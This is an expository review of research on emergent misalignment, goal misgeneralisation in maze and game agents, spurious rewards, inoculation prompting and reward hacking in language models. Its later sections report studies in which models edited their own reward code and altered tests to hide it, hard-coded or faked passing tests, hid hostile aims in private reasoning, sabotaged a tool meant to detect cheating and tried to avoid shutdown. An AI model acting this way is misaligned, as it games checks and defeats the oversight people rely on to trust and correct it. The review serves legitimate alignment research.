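Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave hostile answers on other subjects. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models, fine-tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds.

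Only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. For example, training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.99 points out of 10 with the first seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 with the second, which was. This isn't strong evidence that the seed decides whether a model becomes misaligned. A drop of 1.02 in another model was significant, so whether a drop is significant can depend on how much the model's answers vary. Two seeds per model are also too few to show how common each outcome is.

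The length of training had a clearer effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models every few training steps and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

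Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a better-aligned solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The apparent advantages in alignment shrank as they tested the models on more questions. Lower loss generally went with more misalignment whatever the schedule, so this result is also stable, though the comparison of schedules covers only one model and one data set.

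Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, describe a pattern that could account for both findings. They compared how often a model shows a trait, such as giving unsafe answers, in the subject it was trained on and in other subjects. Across many settings, the two rates approximately followed a line:

probit(rate elsewhere) = a + b · probit(rate in the trained subject)

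The probit of a rate is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. These changes reduced the trait outside the trained subject mainly by making the model learn it less well within that subject.

When the line is steep, giving up a little of the trait in the trained subject can greatly reduce it elsewhere. If a is −4 and b is 2, a model that shows the trait 98% of the time in the trained subject shows it 54% of the time elsewhere. If gentler training lowers the first rate to 90%, the second falls to about 8%. Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping could therefore work well without leading to a different kind of solution, although they measured skill at a task and not the rate of a trait.

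Changing which layers were trained sometimes changed the slope itself. For unsafe behaviour, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the later layers gave a shallower line. The models still learned the behaviour well in the trained subject but showed less of it in other subjects. If b were 1 in the example and a stayed at −4, a rate of 98% in the trained subject would correspond to a rate of only about 3% in other subjects.

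## Small trained agents: tests of which goal they learned

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers first train it in environments where two goals require the same actions, as in the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues. They then freeze its weights and test it in environments where the two goals require different actions. The test can identify the learned goal only if the agent still acts competently in the new environments.

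### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first tests of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents. The best-known test used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In test levels where the coin was somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

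The share of coins collected can be a misleading measure of which goal an agent learned, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

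Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and the effect grew with higher percentages. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of every training level. Their agent went for coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the left or middle part.

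Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

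Even in CoinRun, it is hard to say exactly which goal the agent learned. The training method, PPO, trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 trials the agent went straight through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so one can't infer a policy's goal from the critic's estimates used to train it.

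### Colour, shape and the order of training

Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with the training reward, which had never distinguished colour from shape, so the agent's preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

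Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents usually followed shape more than colour. They trained 12 agents to find one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents to find a second object. They tested all 108 on every pair of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training.

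They checked whether each agent's choices fitted a single list of scores, with

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function. If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required such consistency, because each training maze had contained only one object.

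After a second stage of training, agents still preferred features of their first target that were not part of the second. If the two targets shared a feature, agents also learned a weaker preference for the new feature. A simple model reproduces both effects. In it, the logit for approaching an object is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape, with all weights starting at 0. An agent trained on red crosses until it approaches them 99.9% of the time has a weight of 3.45 on red and 3.45 on crosses. When it then starts training on black crosses, it already approaches them 97% of the time, so it has little left to learn. It ends with 5.18 on crosses, 1.73 on black and still 3.45 on red. It therefore prefers red to black, although its latest training rewarded only black objects. If the two stages are swapped, it prefers black to red.

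Brown and Young's own method is a more detailed version of this idea. It tracks a few hidden variables through training and predicts with good accuracy, from the training history alone, how the agent will choose between new objects. This supports the view that the path of training matters, but also suggests its effect can be predicted.

### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

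In these mazes there is only one direct path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start together and then fork, and the fork is where the network has to choose. Mini and colleagues ran 10,000 random mazes, discarded those with no fork or with the cheese in the training region, and kept just over 5,000. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. They then predicted the outcome from three distances:

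- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were larger. Together, the distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes not used in the fit, with 38% fewer errors than guessing the same outcome for every maze. The distance from the cheese to the top right region alone predicted 77.5% correctly, which accounts for more than half of the improvement over that constant guess.

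Mini and colleagues emphasised the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. An agent that seeks cheese efficiently should respond only to the number of steps, so they inferred that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, this distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them. The other two distances had effects in the same direction in all 13.

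They next looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high values where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing the values in them with those the network had computed for another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

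Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% if the cheese was in a different place and by 0.88% if it was in the same place. Swapping 11 other random channels changed them by about 0.6% in both cases. All these numbers may be so small because the average includes many corridor squares, where the agent has little to decide.

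Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this layer to 5.5. This often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere, but it worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. They scored such edits by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct step towards the chosen square. In mazes of 13×13 squares, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Even with a probability of 0.7 per step, the agent has only a 3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the study did not find.

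Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, as one would expect from shard theory. (Turner supervised the work.) A simpler description is that the network heads up and to the right, and turns towards the cheese if the cheese is close enough. The two descriptions predict the same choices at the forks, and both require the network to represent where the cheese is.

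An experiment by Mini and colleagues seems to favour the simpler description. They computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the network less likely to go for the cheese, usually in the same way as hiding the cheese would. Adding it did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese. This is what one would expect if the difference signals that cheese is present, but not if it controls how strongly the network pursues cheese. The corner does not fully describe the network's goal either, because the network often stops short of it and in some mazes reaches neither the corner nor the cheese.

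The edits show that later layers steer towards whatever place the channels mark, even through unfamiliar corridors, which the network could not do by following a memorised route. So there is good evidence for several context-dependent influences on the network's behaviour. Calling them goals is justified only in the loose sense that it helps to predict what the network does.

### Planning inside a Sokoban player

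An agent can head for the wrong place without planning, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The best evidence that training can produce internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. Its training was model-free, meaning it was given no model of the game to plan with.

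Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's activations, to predict where the player would walk and which way it would push the boxes. To test whether the network used this information, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player and 200 with a short and a long path for a box, then altered the activations to favour the long path. Altering the last layer made the player walk the long path in 98.8% of cases and push the box along the long path in 80.6%. Alterations of similar size in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

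In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could read box moves from the network 50 steps in advance with at least 90% accuracy. The network sometimes moves the player in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plans were less accurate than usual when the circling began, and they improved faster than usual during it. Forcing the player to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The network evidently gives up a little reward to gain time to finish its plan.

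*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out part of the network's method from its weights. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using weights that encode how each move changes a position. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path take over. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Four networks trained from other seeds had the same kind of structure.

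Whether this is search depends on how the network chooses between plans. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once, but their only evidence that the network evaluates its plans is a set of examples. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans and pick the best. In the later account, paths compete through the strength of their activations. The Sokoban network therefore has something close to a mesa-optimiser's search, but nobody has found an objective inside it.

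These results bear on Turner's argument about reward, which covers only model-free policy gradient methods. The Sokoban network learned to plan under a method of this kind, so we can't tell from the training method alone whether an agent plans. But the network plans how to get boxes onto targets, which also brings reward. A planner aiming for reward and one aiming to put boxes on targets would make the same plans, and none of the three studies distinguished between them. Researchers could do so by adapting the CoinRun test, for example by training with targets of one colour and then testing with objects of that colour that aren't targets.

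### Training on regret

Goal misgeneralisation can arise even if a small fraction of training levels separate the two goals. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and reaching it always gives a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops when the average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum, it may produce this agent, which gets no reward in mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere.

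Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, level) = best return on the level − return of π on the level

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimise this worst-case regret. In the example, the adversary would choose the 1% of mazes where going to the corner has a regret of 1. The agent would then have to find the cheese almost every time to reduce its worst-case regret to 0.02.

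Their first theorem generalises the problem. Let α be the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy during training, β the share after training, and ε the optimisation error remaining after training. Assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that, on each distinguishing level, at least one way of pursuing the proxy perfectly falls short of the best true return by more than C. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but later pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy, because it leaves out inductive bias.

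The second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return after training is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. This holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal on all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels.

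This guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce levels where the goals call for different behaviour, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If the coin is at the end wall in every available level, regret training cannot distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. If the reward is wrong in rare situations, the adversary may concentrate on those situations.

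Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on average reward with regret-based methods in three grid games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. In CoinRun it took 2% at most, so there is no general threshold. One regret method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also edits these levels to make new ones. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained with each of the regret methods tested found the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. When a program supplied the true best return for each level, the advanced method worked in all three games even when only one level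 in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

Outside such games, nobody knows the best possible return, so the practical version uses the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level. This estimate made the advanced method do worse than ordinary training in the game where the agent collects keys and earns its reward by opening chests. Most training levels have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy there, but test levels have many keys and few chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. When it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is the value of two chests. The adversary then has no reason to choose that level. Training could not correct for a reward the agent had never found, as with the Q-learner that never left its first route.

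### What carries over to language models

The agents in this section began with random weights and learned about coins and cheese only through reward. A language model already has concepts of its task, its users and the process that grades it when reinforcement learning begins. The yellow-line and coloured-shape experiments both used small image networks in mazes, yet their results differ on whether colour or shape matters more. Neither is a safe basis for predicting which of its many concepts a language model will come to pursue.

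The experiments on CoinRun, mazes and chests also did not include reward itself among the goals they compared. An agent that went for the coin wherever it was could have been pursuing either the coin or the reward, and CoinRun would not distinguish the two. The experiments show that a competent agent trained on a correct reward can still learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model that understands grading would choose a high grade over a finished task.

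Brown and Young chose mazes because they could vary every stage of training, and they point out that developers also train frontier models in several stages. They found that early goals persist, which suggests that a value a language model acquires in an early stage of training might survive later reinforcement learning. This is harder to test in a language model than in the maze agents, whose possible goals were 24 objects that researchers could list and test in every pair. With a language model, researchers have to guess which goals might have earned the same reward before they can design a situation that separates them.

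## Experiments that train language models on chosen rewards

When researchers choose the reward themselves, they know exactly what training rewarded and can compare it with what the model learned. They can also keep the reward fixed and change the starting model or the instructions in the training prompts. Some experiments in this section use no reward and instead fine-tune a model on answers the researchers picked. This has the same effect on the parameters as giving those answers a reward of 1 and all others 0, except that the model doesn't have to find the answers itself.

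### Rewarding answers at random

Developers often train language models to reason by having a program check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this check with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

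| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the strangest case. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and computes an advantage for each:

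advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a coin toss rewards four of eight answers, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. When most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the unrewarded ones tend to be too, so on average the toss doesn't favour correct answers over wrong ones.

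Shao and colleagues noticed that the model's method changed during training. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than answers without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

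Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, used code in 92.2% of its answers but got 39.9% right with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding wrong answers made this model use less code, and its accuracy rose. The same kind of reward made the other model use more code, and its accuracy rose too. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly improved only if the reward contained real information about the answers.

Code can't be the whole explanation, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If every answer had used code and 60.9% had been right, the gain would have been 11.5 points, about half of the observed 21.4. Shao and colleagues give writing code and repeating less as examples of habits that training can amplify. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model improved under spurious rewards on just two types of task, even though it almost never wrote code before or after training.

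Much of the gain was also possible without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to claims that training improves reasoning when it doesn't at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. On a harder competition written after the models' training data cutoff, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

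### Why a coin toss can help

One explanation for why random rewards can improve a model is clipping, a part of the GRPO training algorithm that limits how much one round of training can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 80% probability can rise by 16 percentage points, but a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2. Shao and colleagues think this favours whatever the model already does most. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

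Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They expect random rewards to help accurate models more, because such models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They found gains in Llama models too. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in 2026.

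Another explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), this contamination makes the results unreliable, because training may only bring out memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch a model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A real improvement would meet the same condition, so this method can't show that the answers were memorised.

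Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They used copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its training. A copy from early in pretraining learned almost nothing from either rewards for correct answers or random rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining initially answered 2.5% of the questions correctly. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on more carefully selected text, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

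They then trained these two later copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later of the two gained more, whichever copy had written the answers. It gained 4.5 points against the other's 0.6 on the earlier copy's answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 on its own. Both copies trained on the same answers, so the quality of the rewarded answers, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, can't explain the difference. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, some runs raised a third copy's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%.

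So a reward that contains no information about the right answer can still make a model better at giving it, if the model already has most of the ability and the prompt brings it out. But training this way is unreliable. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points for only three copies. Identifying the successful runs would also require the correct answers.

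These results make it harder to infer anything from a rising score. In the coin-toss runs, what changed depended mostly on the starting network and very little on the reward. But for OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, whether the reward tracked correctness made a very large difference.

### The same answers under different instructions

Training a model on exactly the same answers can also produce different traits if the prompts differ. Two teams showed this in 2025 using supervised fine-tuning and a technique both called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

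Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to hard-code answers in this way. It hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly when the training prompts had asked for code that worked only on the given test. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was hard-coded. They suggest that it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

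The method also made models rely less on misleading patterns in data. In one set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. Telling the model during training to score such reviews highly made it rely on ambience much less when the pattern was reversed. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, were much less effective.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If the model was told in the training prompts that it always spoke Spanish, it answered in English after training but still often used capitals. If it was told that it always used capitals, it later answered in Spanish without them. Tan and colleagues think that stating a trait in the prompt makes it less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

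Two weights are enough to show how this could work. Let the logit for answering in Spanish be *b*, plus *c* if the instruction is present. Suppose *b* starts at −3 and *c* at 6, so the model speaks Spanish 5% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. Training then raises the rate on the training prompts to 99%:

| Training prompts | Final *b* | Spanish without any instruction |
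|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.6 | 99% |
| An instruction that already works (*c* starts at 6) | −2.2 | 10% |
| An instruction that has no effect at first (*c* starts at 0) | 0.8 | 69% |

If the instruction already brings out the behaviour before training, the logit has little further to rise, and the two weights share that rise. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which bring out a behaviour more strongly before training usually suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In one clear exception, no instruction made the Qwen model hard-code before training, yet some suppressed hard-coding very well afterwards, perhaps because the model learned to follow them while it was learning to cheat.

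The same model shows why the trait can come back. With the second kind of training prompt, *c* ends at 6.8, so a later prompt that resembles the instruction and activates *c* at half strength would make the model speak Spanish 77% of the time. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect after fine-tuning on insecure code. Training with an instruction that described the model as malicious largely prevented hostile answers on other subjects, but telling the trained model that it writes insecure code could still produce them, although no training prompt had included that statement.

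Small changes in wording also matter. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong solutions to maths problems. Telling the model to behave as if the solution was correct worked well, but telling it to respond as if the solution was correct worked much less well. A developer also has to know which bad behaviour to ask for.

Training a model on correct answers can still teach it to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to exploit tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the remaining answers with the instruction deleted. The model then exploited tests more often than before. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning that led to them included more discussion of exploits than usual. Training strengthened that reasoning too, much as in Turner's pizza example.

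### Strong pressure on a flawed reward model

If many questions have no answer that a program can check, developers often use a reward model, an imperfect imitation of people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score approximately followed

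true reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5, and is back at zero when d is 12.2. The policies that Karwowski and colleagues computed for small environments follow the same rise and fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

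Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, asked which faults a policy learns from which reward model. Their models came from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and had one to two billion parameters. Two larger reward models together served as the measure of true quality. They put both scores on a common scale and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in the reward model's score)

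The unbacked share is the fraction of the rise in the reward model's score that is not matched by a rise in true quality. If the score rises by 2 and true quality by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. Tests that picked the best of many sampled answers covered all three model families, but only Qwen and Llama models were trained with reinforcement learning. At the end of that training, the unbacked share was between 41% and 66%.

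They then asked each model neutral factual questions, and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, which an honest model would say it couldn't verify.

| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
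| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so both policies learned to invent them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, so both policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Both reward models failed to penalise agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave it higher scores, and the policies didn't become more agreeable. This is what one would expect from the policy gradient.

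True quality levelled off in these runs rather than collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600, and almost all of the later gain in score was unbacked by any gain in quality. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for preventing a collapse, and a looser penalty led to a larger fall in quality. Better reward models also helped. When they picked the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share of the gain averaged 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% with those trained on 80,000.

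Occasional checks against the true measure reduced the problem further, and frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones. Models checked on 20% of their answers beat the starting model in 71.4% of comparisons, compared with 67.2% for models checked on 2% with a penalty ten times as large, and 66.6% for models trained without checks. Penalising long answers gave worse results than doing nothing.

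These results can all be explained without assuming that the policies pursue a high score. Wang and colleagues examined pairs of answers with about the same true quality but very different scores, and found no text addressed to the grader and very little self-praise. The policies had learned styles that raised their scores. An agent that understood its grader and pursued reward might have learned the same styles, so the experiment doesn't rule that motive out.

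### From exploiting tests to tampering with rewards

Reward-seeking would be a more natural explanation if a model trained on one kind of exploit went on to interfere with the reward itself. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, first by echoing the user's political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested it in a setting it hadn't trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

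The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that hadn't gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below about 3 in 100,000. The training made tampering dozens of times more common, but it remained very rare. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

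Both sides of the argument over reward can use this result. The model wasn't a reward optimiser, because it passed up an easy reward more than 99.8% of the time. But training can make an exploit common even if it is rare at first. The model was only tested in the final setting, not trained in it. If further training had given each successful edit a high reward, the policy gradient would have reinforced the editing.

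In 2025, Taylor and colleagues found a broader change after fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless exploits, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude grader was known to count. The model then preferred graders who knew less and, when asked to write its own reward function, wrote one that gave it high scores. These behaviours look like generalisation towards reward, but the model also talked of ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, neither of which would have improved its scores. Tan and colleagues found that their instruction describing the model as malicious also worked for data of this kind.

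The study closest to commercial training is by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2025. They used extra documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used and knew to be exploitable. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that all tests had passed. The model learned to cheat in these ways, and at the same point in training its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour got worse.

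The model showed hostility and sabotage that its training had not rewarded. When asked a simple question about its goals, about half of the time it planned in its private reasoning to hide hostile aims. When asked to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of attempts. The resulting tools were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

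Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

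In that last experiment, the rewards and the rewarded tricks were almost the same with and without the new instruction, but the model generalised very differently. If the training had simply taught it to value reward, permission to cheat should have made little difference. The result fits better with the view that training selects a character, because cheating suggests a hostile character only when it goes against the developers' wishes. The remaining 10% to 25% of the misbehaviour could still have other causes, including some interest in reward.

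### How closely arranged training resembles ordinary training

These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers changed one thing at a time. The inoculation results, for example, show that instructions in training can change what a model learns from the same answers. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often such effects occur elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately created the conditions for them. MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, told their model about the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked.

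That help matters more if the model was unlikely to find the exploits alone. Each reinforcement learning run by Wang and colleagues sampled 307,200 answers. If a model would try a certain exploit once in 100,000 answers, a run of that length would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If it was the only success in a group of eight, GRPO would give it an advantage of 2.6, compared with −0.4 for each of the others. Telling the model about the exploit would then mostly save time. If the model would try it only once in ten million answers, the chance falls to 3%, and the researchers may have produced behaviour that an ordinary run of that length would almost never reach. Commercial runs may be much longer, and their starting models may already have learned about such exploits from their training text.

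Fine-tuning on exploits that someone else wrote also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the examples can be very unlike anything the model would have written. According to Tan and colleagues, surprising examples change a model's general behaviour more. A model that finds an exploit itself will usually learn from less surprising answers. The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that its behaviour can still change broadly, because their model had to produce its own cheats during reinforcement learning. But their model had first read about the cheats, so the study doesn't settle how a model would change if it discovered every exploit unaided.

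## Frontier language models: do they pursue what their graders reward?

A model that pursues its task and one that pursues its grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Developers try to make sure that graders do this, so they can't tell from a good training record which kind of model they have. They can test for the difference by changing what the model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

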